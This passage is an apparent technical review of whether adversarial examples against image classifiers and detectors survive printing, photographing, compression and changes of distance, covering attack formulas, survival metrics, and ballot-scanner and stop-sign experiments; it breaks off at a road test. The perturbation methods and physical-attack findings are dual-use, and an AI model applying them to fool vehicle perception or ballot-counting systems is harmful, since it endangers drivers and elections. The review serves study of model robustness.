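# Robustness of Adversarial Examples: Survival by Chance and Deliberate Search

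## What it means for an adversarial example to survive a transformation

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to optical illusions for machines. Most of the research concerns images. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person. A neural network labelled the original a panda, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence.

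In that experiment, the altered image went straight into the network. Outside the laboratory, an image usually changes before it reaches a network. A phone may compress it, a website may resize it, or a camera may photograph a printed copy at a slight angle. Any such change is a transformation, and an adversarial example survives it if the model still gives a wrong answer afterwards. Researchers have disagreed about how often this happens, partly because they made their examples and counted the survivors in different ways.

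### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image. Its input is a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers. Its output is a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is its top-1 answer. Researchers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true label is among the five most probable. Many of the experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even good classifiers err on ordinary photographs. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% for Inception v3, a widely used Google network.

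The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Its budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one number. With ε = 16, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses budgets of 16 or less in its main experiments, because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

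The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the altered image look the same to a person, which nobody has managed to define exactly. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that two images with similar pixel values look alike, but an image rotated by a few degrees also looks like the original even though many of its pixel values have changed a great deal. An everyday transformation can therefore change pixel values far more than the perturbation that has to survive it.

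To explain why a tiny perturbation can work, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises each number with a positive weight and lowers each number with a negative weight by ε. If there are *n* numbers and the weights have average size *m*, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With 268,203 numbers, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 1, the total rises by about 2,682, although no number changes by more than 1. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its increases and decreases cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

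This explanation also gives a reason to doubt that adversarial examples will survive transformations. The perturbation works because its increases and decreases in pixel values match the network's sensitivity at each pixel. Shifting, blurring or compressing the image may spoil this match. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens, if at all.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

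The four standard methods described below are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the internals of the model. (A black-box attacker sees only its outputs.) They rely on a cost function,

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X),$$

which is small when the classifier gives label *y* a high probability for image *X*, and large when it gives *y* a low one. Training lowers the cost of the right labels by adjusting the network. An attack leaves the network alone and adjusts the image. An untargeted attack raises the cost of the true label and accepts whatever wrong label results; a targeted attack lowers the cost of one wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

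The oldest of the four is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big).$$

For each number in the image, the gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The method ignores the steepness and moves every number up or down, in the direction that raises the loss, by the maximum amount allowed in a single step.

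Kurakin and colleagues turned this into a basic iterative method, which takes many small steps:

$$X_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{ X_N + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{true})) \big\}, \qquad X_0 = X.$$

Each step changes every number by α, which they set to 1, and then computes the gradient again, because the best direction at the original image may no longer be best a few steps away. Clipping returns any number that has changed by more than the budget, or left the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. For a budget of 16, they took 20 steps.

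Both methods are untargeted, and on ImageNet that can produce dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class method therefore picks the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and heads for it:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X), \qquad X_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{ X_N - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL})) \big\}.$$

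The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen label. Replacing the least likely label with any other wrong label gives a general targeted attack.

The fourth method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big( x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)) \big).$$

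Here *L* is the loss, θ is the network's fixed weights, and *S* is the set of permitted perturbations. After each step, the projection Π moves the image to the nearest one whose perturbation is in *S*. If *S* is a per-pixel budget, projecting is the same as clipping, so the formula is the basic iterative method in more general notation. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point within the budget, and repeated the search from as many as 100,000 such points for a single image. The resulting perturbations were far apart, but all raised the loss by about the same amount.

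That finding bears on survival. If an image has a great many perturbations that work about equally well, some may withstand rotation or compression better than others, and nothing in the four formulas favours those that do. None of the formulas contains a transformation. (Expectation over transformation, the method with which Athalye and colleagues later searched for lasting perturbations, puts one in.)

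### Counting the survivors

To measure how well examples last, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. Let *C(X, y)* equal 1 if the classifier gives image *X* the label *y* and 0 if it does not, and let a bar over *C* swap the two values. For *n* images and a transformation *T*, the destruction rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k_{true})\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k_{true})}\;C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k_{true})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k_{true})\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k_{true})}}.$$

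The denominator counts the images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The numerator counts how many of those it gets right again after the transformation.

In an invented case, a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and the perturbation fools it on 60 of those 80. After the transformation, the classifier is right again on 15 of the 60. The destruction rate is therefore 15/60, or 25%, and the other 45 adversarial examples have survived. The calculation excludes the 20 images the classifier got wrong from the start and the 20 on which the attack failed.

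Athalye and colleagues needed something different, since they were testing whether a single object could fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Their measure, adversariality, is the share of transformations under which one example *x′* receives the label that the attacker chose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, C(t(x'), y_{adv}) \,\big].$$

*T* is now a distribution of transformations, such as rotations up to some angle combined with brightness levels within some range, and 𝔼 denotes the average over it. In practice, the experimenter draws many transformations at random and counts how often the example receives the chosen label. An example that receives it in 900 of 1,000 draws has an adversariality of 90%.

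### What the counts leave out

The destruction rate counts any wrong label as survival. A 2016 post on the blog decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, asked whether the images that still fooled the classifier after being photographed got the same wrong label as before, which matters to an attacker who wants a particular mistake. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. Its adversariality, which counts only the intended label, was 82%, although 98% of the photographs were misclassified.

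The destruction rate also does not measure the strength of the attack. Suppose that one method fools the classifier on 10 images and loses 1 of them to compression, while another fools it on 80 and loses 40. The second method has the higher destruction rate, 50% compared with 10%, but it still fools the classifier on 40 images after compression, while the first does so on only 9. Many papers instead report the success rate after the transformation, which combines strength and durability. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports this rate for noise, compression, rotation and cropping.

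Adversariality does not show where an example fails, because it is an average over the transformations the experimenter chose. A value of 90% could mean that the example fails occasionally at any distance, or that it fails every time from close up. The difference matters for a car approaching a sign, because in the second case the example would stop working once the car got close.

A more serious difficulty is that a transformation can cause errors by itself. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that small random rotations and shifts of unperturbed images cut accuracy by up to 30%. When they searched for the worst rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to about a tenth of the image), the top-1 accuracy of an ImageNet classifier fell from 76% to 31%.

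In the invented case above, the classifier still got 45 of the 60 images wrong after the transformation. Suppose that the transformation alone would make it misclassify one clean image in ten. Then about 6 of the 60 images would have been wrong without any perturbation, and the 15 that became correct should be divided by the remaining 54, which gives 28%. If the transformation alone made the classifier misclassify half of the clean images, the same 15 would be half of the 30 that could have become correct. The destruction rate is 25% in both cases. If the transformation were so severe that the classifier recognised nothing, the destruction rate would be zero and every adversarial example would appear to survive.

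To separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the transformation, researchers can put the unaltered images through the same transformation and count the errors there too. Kurakin and colleagues did this by photographing clean prints beside the perturbed ones. In one batch, printing and photographing alone lowered accuracy on the clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%. The correction is much larger in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which tested a detector, a model that finds objects in a scene and draws a labelled box round each. The detector found clean printed stop signs in 65% of photographs taken from half a metre but in only 28% from a metre and a half. At the greater distance, it found signs perturbed with the iterative method in 27%. Lu and colleagues divided the perturbed rate by the clean rate to get a "relative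 detection rate" of 96%. The perturbation therefore had almost no effect, although the 27% alone would suggest a successful attack.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such a control. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) found that shifting clean images sideways by 15% of their width lowered ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points, and rotating them by 10 degrees lowered it by about 1.2. Yet *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift has up to a 30% chance of changing a network's output. These figures come from different networks and set-ups, but both kinds of result could hold for one network, because accuracy measures only the net change, and newly misclassified images can be offset by newly corrected ones. Shifman and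 Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that even in newer, state-of-the-art models, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the predicted representation of about 40% of test images. The safest control is therefore to compare the clean and transformed versions of the same images one by one.

This problem affects adversariality much less. When Athalye and colleagues applied random transformations to flat images, the classifier labelled the clean originals correctly only 70.0% of the time, but it gave them the attacker's chosen label just 0.01% of the time, because an accidental error almost never lands on one particular label out of 1,000. The baseline is still essential when any failure counts as a success for the attack, and some recent work reports it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives attack success rates of 90% and 100% on two robot-control models after severe image compression,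 alongside clean baselines of 23% and 14%.

### Two accounts of survival

On one account, ordinary adversarial examples often survive transformations without help. Kurakin and colleagues printed their images and photographed them with a phone, making "no particular effort" to help them survive, and many still fooled the classifier. They considered this result a lower bound and expected that an attacker who accounted for the camera could do better.

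On the other account, ordinary adversarial examples fail when transformed, and finding ones that survive takes a deliberate search. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already reported that applying the network to a different region of the image almost restored its accuracy. Lu and colleagues concluded from their stop signs that changes of distance and angle undo most physical attacks. They left open whether anyone could construct an example that worked under most viewing conditions, and thought that if nobody could, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact". Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He agreed that standard examples "do fail under image transformations", but presented images designed to be robust that survived them.

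The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Kurakin and colleagues reported that photography destroyed a good share of their examples, and Athalye and colleagues accept that printed examples can fool a classifier when the camera faces the page roughly head-on. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), likewise describes the printed examples as working only in limited settings. The remaining dispute is over how well an example made without regard to transformations can be expected to survive them. The answer may well differ between a head-on photograph and a drive past a sign, or between attack methods. It also depends on how survival is measured. If a picture of a cat, perturbed to pass for a desktop computer, is classified as a lynx after a rotation, it counts as surviving under the destruction rate but not under adversariality.

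Survival of the first kind can be called survival by chance, where "chance" means only that the method which made the perturbation did not reward survival. The term does not imply randomness. The same file, compressed at the same setting and given to the same network, will normally produce the same answer every time, and there may be a good reason why one perturbation lasts and another does not. The term also does not depend on whether the attack was targeted. The least-likely-class method aims at one particular label and still leaves survival to chance, whereas a deliberate search for robustness could accept any wrong label.

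## Printed photographs: survival that nobody sought

The strongest evidence for survival by chance is the 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial examples. The attack method heavily affected how many photographs still fooled the classifier, and the method that worked best on the digital files was the least effective after printing and photographing.

### From file to photograph

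The classifier was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. For each attack method and budget, Kurakin and colleagues took 102 images, made a perturbed copy of each, and printed the clean and perturbed versions in pairs, several pairs to a sheet. They used ordinary equipment, as decomposition.al points out: a Ricoh office printer set to 600 dots per inch and a Nexus 5x phone. They photographed the pages by hand in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. They otherwise deliberately left lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled, because they wanted some of the variation that might break a delicate perturbation.

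Each sheet had QR codes in its corners. A program located the codes in the photograph, warped the photograph to return them to their known positions, and cut out the individual pictures. The warp removed most of the tilt and difference in scale before the pictures reached the classifier, but the changes to colour and fine detail from printing and photographing remained.

Kurakin and colleagues tested each combination of method and budget on two sets of images. For the "average case", they picked the 102 images at random. For the "prefiltered case", which represented an attacker who can choose which image to attack, they kept only images on which the attack had clearly worked before printing. The classifier had to label the clean version correctly, leave the true label out of its top five predictions for the perturbed version, and give its top prediction a probability of at least 0.8. One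 would expect these examples to survive printing and photographing better than random ones.

### The best attack on the files was the worst on paper

With the largest budget, ε = 16, the top-1 results were as follows. The first three columns of figures are for the random images.

| Method | Accuracy on perturbed files | Accuracy on photographs of perturbed prints | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
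|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method fooled the classifier on almost every file, but in the photographs it lowered accuracy by only about 11 percentage points compared with clean prints. The fast method lowered it by about 43 points. An attacker who tested the three methods only on files would have chosen a less effective one for printed photographs.

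Smaller perturbations generally failed more often. At ε = 2, the destruction rates for random images were 61.1% for the fast method, 71.7% for the basic iterative method and 82.1% for the least-likely-class method. Across all perturbation sizes and both sets of images, the rates ranged from 5.1% to 93.1%, so no single figure describes how often ordinary adversarial examples survive being photographed.

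The individual rates are also rough. The fast method at ε = 16 fooled the classifier on only about 50 of the random images, so a destruction rate of 12.5% means about six pictures. But the differences between the three methods are much larger than a handful of pictures could produce, and the methods rank in the same order at every budget.

Many of the surviving mistakes were mild. In photographs of images made with the fast method, the true label was still among the classifier's top five predictions 67.7% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using this method could expect about two-thirds of the photographed images to get a wrong top answer, but only about one-third to lose the true label from the top five.

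### Why confident examples broke more often

At every budget, prefiltering lowered the destruction rate for the fast method, as expected, but raised it for both iterative methods. With the iterative methods, examples that had fooled the classifier with high confidence were more likely to fail in a photograph than examples made from random images.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle co-adaptations, meaning that the changes to different pixels depend on one another. Each step starts from the exact values that the previous steps left behind, and adjusts the image to suit them. If the printer then alters some of those values, the remaining changes may no longer do anything useful. The fast method's changes all come from a single step and do not build on each other in this way, so losing some of them should weaken the attack without wrecking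 it. (Later work approaches the same question through geometry, by asking how large the region of misclassified images around an adversarial example is.)

The filter may explain part of the reversal, because it kept different kinds of image for different methods. The least-likely-class method fools the classifier on nearly every image, so the filter must mainly have removed images that the classifier found hard even when clean. Consistent with this, the classifier correctly labelled 93.3% of the photographed clean prints in the prefiltered set for the basic iterative method and 95.8% in the set for the least-likely-class method, compared with 72.9% and 71.1% in the random sets. The classifier is more likely to label an easily recognised image correctly once printing has weakened the perturbation. The fast method fails more often, so for it the filter would have favoured images that a single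 step could make the classifier mislabel, and accuracy on the clean prints rose only from 79.8% to 81.8%.

This selection effect cannot explain why the fast method did best overall. The accuracy figures for random images count every picture, whether or not the attack had worked on the file, and the fast method is still well ahead, so its cruder perturbation did last better.

The fast method also changes the image more in total. It moves nearly every number in the image by the full budget, while an iterative method may raise a number at one step and lower it at the next, so many numbers end up short of the limit. According to decomposition.al, the fast method's images are also the most visibly altered. Some of their durability probably comes from the size of the change alone. Size does not seem to explain all of it, because the fast method at ε = 4 had a destruction rate of 46.7%, still well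 below the 72.2% of the least-likely-class method at ε = 16.

### Which changes do the damage

Photographing a print changes the image in many ways at once. To separate these changes, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images with each method at ε = 16, then applied one artificial transformation at a time.

Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. None of the transformations destroyed every example. The fast method's examples were again the most durable and the least-likely-class examples the least durable, this time with all three methods applied to the same images.

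The difference between the two groups of transformations makes sense if the perturbation's effect depends on its pattern of increases and decreases from pixel to pixel. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, and raising the contrast amplifies the perturbation along with the picture. Both preserve the pattern, except where pixel values reach their minimum or maximum. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so adjacent increases and decreases cancel. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and noise adds changes of its own.

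This also helps to explain how a perturbation of at most 16 levels can survive being printed and photographed. Jan, Messou and colleagues, in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 30 ImageNet pictures, photographed them from the front, and measured a mean squared difference of about 1,789 between file and photograph. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of about 42 levels, far more than the perturbation. If much of this change consists of smooth shifts in colour and brightness, the brightness and contrast results suggest that the perturbation could survive those shifts, and the harm would come from the loss of fine detail.

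### What the photographs did not test

The camera faced the page, and the software corrected the small tilts that remained. Kurakin and colleagues say they did not look for extreme angles or lighting. Their result therefore shows that many perturbations survive the colour errors, blur and noise of a printer and a phone. It provides little evidence about large changes of distance or viewpoint, where an attacked system would have no QR codes to use in straightening the picture. Lu and colleagues raised this objection in their work on stop signs.

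The experiment also did not establish whether the wrong label stayed the same, which matters most for the least-likely-class method. At ε = 16, about 28% of that method's random examples survived, but anywhere from none to all of them could have kept the chosen label. Jan and colleagues describe the 2016 test as untargeted, which they call "an easy attack". "Untargeted" fairly describes the scoring, although one of the three methods was designed to produce a chosen label.

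The main experiment was also white-box. Kurakin and colleagues later added a demonstration in which printed images fooled a phone app running a differently trained model. This showed that such an attack was possible, but they did not report a success rate.

### Repeating the test on newer models

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) followed the 2016 design closely but used only six images. Its setup was a colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier. The classifier got five of the clean images right, both as files and as photographs. Projected gradient descent at ε = 16 fooled it on all six files, but it got two right after they were printed and photographed. That would be a destruction rate of 40%, close to the 2016 figure for the basic iterative method, though one image more or less would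 have changed it by 20 points. With the fast method at ε = 16, the classifier got two of the six right both before and after printing. These results fit the 2016 pattern, but six images are too few to confirm it.

The large recent tests concern ballots. Their scenario is a dishonest printing firm that adds a faint perturbation to the blank bubbles on a ballot paper, so that a classifier counts them as filled in. Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked six classifiers in this way, using a refined form of projected gradient descent that made no allowance for printing. At ε = 16, all six misread every one of 500 perturbed blank bubbles when they received the files. After printing and scanning, the share they read correctly was:

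- 0% for a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier;
- 13.6% for CaiT and 84.4% for Twins, both transformers, a newer design than Inception;
- 96.2% for ResNet-20, and 100% for both VGG-16 and a small network, all three of them convolutional networks like Inception.

Since every file had fooled every classifier, these figures are close to destruction rates. The attack, budget, printer and scanner were the same throughout, yet the rate ranged across classifiers from none of the images to all of them. The 2016 experiment used only one classifier, so it could not have shown this variation.

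In a linear classifier, each pixel contributes separately to the total, so there is nothing to co-adapt. Its adversarial examples survived completely, which is consistent with the co-adaptation argument. But most of CaiT's examples also survived, even though CaiT has about 57 million parameters and is far from linear, so a model's simplicity alone does not explain why perturbations survive.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 144,000 printed examples, made with six attacks against four models. Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled. With the same per-pixel budget of 16, accuracy rose from 0% on the files to 100% on the scans for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but only from 50% to 54% for CaiT. An accuracy of 50% on these files usually means that the attack made the model read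 every blank bubble as a vote and failed on every filled one, so roughly 8% of the examples that fooled CaiT as files no longer did so after printing and scanning.

Kamal and colleagues also tested a cap on the total change across the image instead of on each pixel, which lets the attack concentrate larger changes in fewer places. On the digital files, this attack was no more effective than the one with a per-pixel cap, and it was much less effective against VGG-16. After printing and scanning, it was the most effective of the six attacks against three of the four models. VGG-16, which had recovered completely from the per-pixel attack, classified only 70.8% of these scans correctly. As in 2016, the attacks' ranking on files poorly predicted their ranking in print.

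They then checked whether the perturbations that printed most faithfully were the most likely to keep working after printing, and found no relationship. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attack that printed most faithfully by two of their three measures changed only one pixel and had barely worked on the image files before printing.

Ballots differ greatly from photographs of dogs and washing machines. The images are grey and only 40 by 50 pixels, there are two possible answers, and a scanner holds the page flat. Both teams also passed the scans through a network trained to remove printing noise. They did not account for this network when they computed the attacks, and it may well have removed some of the perturbation too. The ballot results show how much survival can vary between models, but they do not update the 2016 percentages.

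### Is the 2016 result a lower bound?

Kurakin and colleagues call their result a lower bound, which is correct as long as the conditions stay the same. An attacker who knows about the camera can always use the ordinary method, so the best available attack must do at least as well. The bound does not apply to a camera further away or off to one side, where the ordinary method might achieve much less.

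Xu and colleagues tested how much room there was above the bound by putting a real printer and camera inside the attack. At each step they printed the current image, photographed it, and measured the classifier's loss on the photograph. Nobody can compute a gradient through a printer, so they calculated the gradient as if printing had changed nothing. They argue that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the gradient has the right direction even if its size is wrong, and the attack uses only the direction.

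With this method, the classifier got none of the six photographs right under projected gradient descent at ε = 4, compared with three under the ordinary version. It got three right when given the digital files of the same perturbed images, so these perturbations fooled it more often after being printed and photographed. For the fast method at ε = 2 there was no gain, and the classifier got four of the six right with either version. The procedure is also laborious, since the whole experiment took 113 printouts, each photographed by hand.

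Simulating the printer avoids that labour. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a page. This is unusually hard because printing the altered image on the same machine puts that machine's traces back. A plain iterative attack succeeded on 100% of image patches as files and on 27.2% after reprinting. When the attack optimised over random transformations and a simulation of printing and scanning, success after reprinting rose to 85.8%. However, much of that gain may have come from the perturbation budget, which was more than 13 times as large. Xu and colleagues' comparison is much smaller, but it kept the budget fixed, so it is the better evidence that modelling the camera helps.

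## Stop signs seen from a moving car: survival that mostly failed

The 2016 photographs hardly tested distance and viewpoint, which change the most for a moving car. A stop sign looks tiny at first and ends up large and slanted at the edge of the frame. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that this change alone makes adversarial signs a minor threat to autonomous vehicles. Their test drive and some later experiments support the argument better than their main table of results does.

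### An earlier result from cropping

There was already evidence from digital images that a change of scale can undo a perturbation. In 2015, Luo and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would push the true label out of the top five predictions. Top-5 accuracy fell from between 78% and 87% to about 1% or less. They then cropped each perturbed image to the box around its main object, resized the crop to fit the network, and classified it again. Accuracy rose to 78.0% for AlexNet, 83.1% for GoogLeNet and 82.6% for VGG.

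That crop requires knowing where the object is. When a program that predicts where people look chose three regions instead, accuracy still recovered to between 71% and 82%.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a network still recognises an object after a crop because training exposes it to objects in many positions and sizes, but that training doesn't give the perturbation the same tolerance. Even a perturbation computed for a cropped image failed when they shifted the crop slightly, which raised AlexNet's accuracy from 1.8% to 76.8%.

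However, the smallest perturbation that fools a network only just fools it, so it should be easy to undo. With larger perturbations, averaging 5.3 levels per pixel, cropping the images to the object raised AlexNet's accuracy only from 11.7% to 54.0%, compared with 81.9% on clean images cropped the same way.

### Stop signs on office paper

Lu and colleagues wanted to show that even a strong attack would fail, so they ran the fast method with a budget of 51, more than three times the largest in the 2016 experiment. They mention that attacks with smaller budgets did even worse, but give no figures.

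They took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car and attacked two models. One was YOLO, a fast detector that other researchers had trained on photographs of everyday scenes, including stop signs. The other was a sign classifier that they trained on German road signs. Because it could not recognise American stop signs, they added 150 of their own pictures to its training data.

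They cropped the signs out of 100 photographs and perturbed them against the detector, then did the same with 30 other photographs against the classifier. Each sign received three perturbations. Two came from the fast method and the basic iterative method, the latter with 20 steps of size 10. The third came from L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, which they used to find the perturbation *R* that minimises

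$$c\,|R| + J(X + R,\, y_{fool}).$$

The first term penalises large perturbations and the second penalises a low probability for the wrong label. The constant *c* sets the balance between them, so this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

The researchers printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. These distances correspond to longer ones for a real sign, because a large American stop sign is 76 centimetres wide and an A4 page is only 21. If the printed sign fills the width of the page, it looks as big from 0.5 and 1.5 metres as the real one does from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres.

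A driver has to react much earlier than that. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a stopping distance of 25.84 metres at 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt, assuming a reaction time of one second. At that speed, both sets of photographs show the sign from distances too short for a comfortable stop.

### Distance usually helped the detector, but not always

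The results were as follows. Each pair of figures gives the value at 0.5 metres and then at 1.5 metres.

| Perturbation made against | Method | Clean prints detected | Perturbed prints detected | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fast | 65%, 28% | 57%, 29% | 78%, 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 65%, 28% | 29%, 27% | 32%, 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 65%, 28% | 34%, 33% | 51%, 93% |
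| Classifier | Fast | 67%, 30% | 47%, 7% | 70%, 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 67%, 30% | 40%, 20% | 60%, 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67%, 30% | 67%, 34% | 90%, 100% |

For the iterative attack on the detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% as the camera moved back. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the pattern is too fine for a camera with a fixed resolution to pick up from further away.

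By contrast, the fast attack on the classifier worked better at the greater distance, where its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. The perturbations made against the classifier were coarser, and Lu and colleagues think this made them easier to detect from far away. They conclude that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and loses its effect at others.

Lu and colleagues used YOLO to score every row of the table, so the lower half tests whether perturbations made against the classifier transfer to the detector. It does not show how the classifier itself would have labelled the photographs. Lu and colleagues had included the classifier in case their way of attacking a detector had some unexpected flaw, but to check for that they would have needed to score the photographs with the classifier too.

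### What the percentages are percentages of

YOLO found only 27% of the perturbed signs at 1.5 metres, so the 86% destruction rate at that distance must refer to a smaller group of signs.

Lu and colleagues give the same formula for the destruction rate as Kurakin and colleagues. The rate is calculated only over images that the model gets right as clean files and wrong as perturbed files. Only 11 of the 100 cropped signs would qualify, because YOLO detected just 11 of the clean crops and the iterative attack hid all of them. No whole number out of 11 gives 32%, since 3 out of 11 is 27% and 4 out of 11 is 36%.

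All twelve published percentages fit if the denominator is instead the number of signs whose clean print YOLO detected from the same distance. For the detector attacks, they correspond to 51, 21 and 33 signs out of 65 at half a metre, and 23, 24 and 26 out of 28 at a metre and a half. For the classifier attacks, they correspond to 14, 12 and 18 out of 20 at half a metre, and 2, 6 and 9 out of 9 at a metre and a half. This denominator is an inference from the numbers, but coincidence is unlikely because only about one in ten whole-number percentages can come from a group of nine.

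If the inference is correct, the figures have a sensible control, because they count only signs the detector could find without a perturbation. But they do not measure survival in the 2016 sense, because for most of these signs the detector had also missed the clean crop, so there was no successful digital attack to survive.

The most surprising result also rests on very few signs. The fall from 70% to 22% is from 14 of 20 signs to 2 of 9. The perturbation hid 6 signs at the shorter distance and 7 at the longer one, so most of the change comes from YOLO finding fewer signs from further away even without the perturbation. The perturbation may still have had a stronger effect at the longer distance, since it hid 7 of the 9 signs that YOLO could find there, and those were presumably the easiest to detect. A barely detected sign may also need less disturbance to disappear.

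Selection also matters for the rise from 32% to 86%, because the first figure is based on 65 signs and the second on only 28, again probably the clearest ones. If all 28 were among the 65, as many as 21 of them could have been detected at half a metre despite the perturbation, a rate of 75% before the camera moved back. The real rate may be much lower, but we would need results for individual signs to know how much of the rise comes from distance.

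The same counts show how noisy the detector was at 1.5 metres. In the iterative test, YOLO detected 4 signs only when they were clean and 3 only when they were perturbed. In the L-BFGS test, the perturbation apparently hid 2 signs and revealed 7. At half a metre, the iterative perturbation hid 44 signs and revealed 8. The perturbations made against the detector clearly worked at the shorter distance but had no measurable effect at the longer one.

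That supports Lu and colleagues' claim about distance, though it is less reassuring than it sounds. With the iterative attack, YOLO detected 29% of the perturbed signs from half a metre and 27% from a metre and a half. The attack made less difference at the longer distance because the clean signs were almost as hard to detect from there. As a car approaches, a clean sign therefore becomes much easier to detect, while a perturbed one stays about as hard.

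Later experiments have the same difficulty. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used life-like cut-outs to test printed patches meant to hide people from a detector. The patches lost their effect as the camera moved away, but the detector also became worse at finding cut-outs without patches.

### The attack may have been weak

Lu and colleagues raise a doubt about their own attack on the detector. YOLO divides an image into a grid and, for each cell, outputs the positions of possible boxes, its confidence that each contains an object, and its confidence in each type of object. An attacker has no single wrong label to aim for, so Lu and colleagues pushed all these outputs towards the same tiny value, which amounts to detecting nothing.

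This worked well on image files. In the full scenes, the iterative attack cut detection from 30% to zero, and the fast attack cut it to 8%. But much of the attack went toward changing numbers unrelated to the stop sign. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their examples relatively weak, and suggest attacking only the confidence for stop signs in future. A perturbation can fool a detector only narrowly on a file, as Luo and colleagues' smallest perturbations did with classifiers, and a modest change of view would then undo it. The stop-sign results are therefore weaker evidence of what a better attack on a detector could do.

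### The drive

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed larger signs on posters, cut them out and attached them to a real stop sign one at a time. They fixed a webcam to the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames a second.

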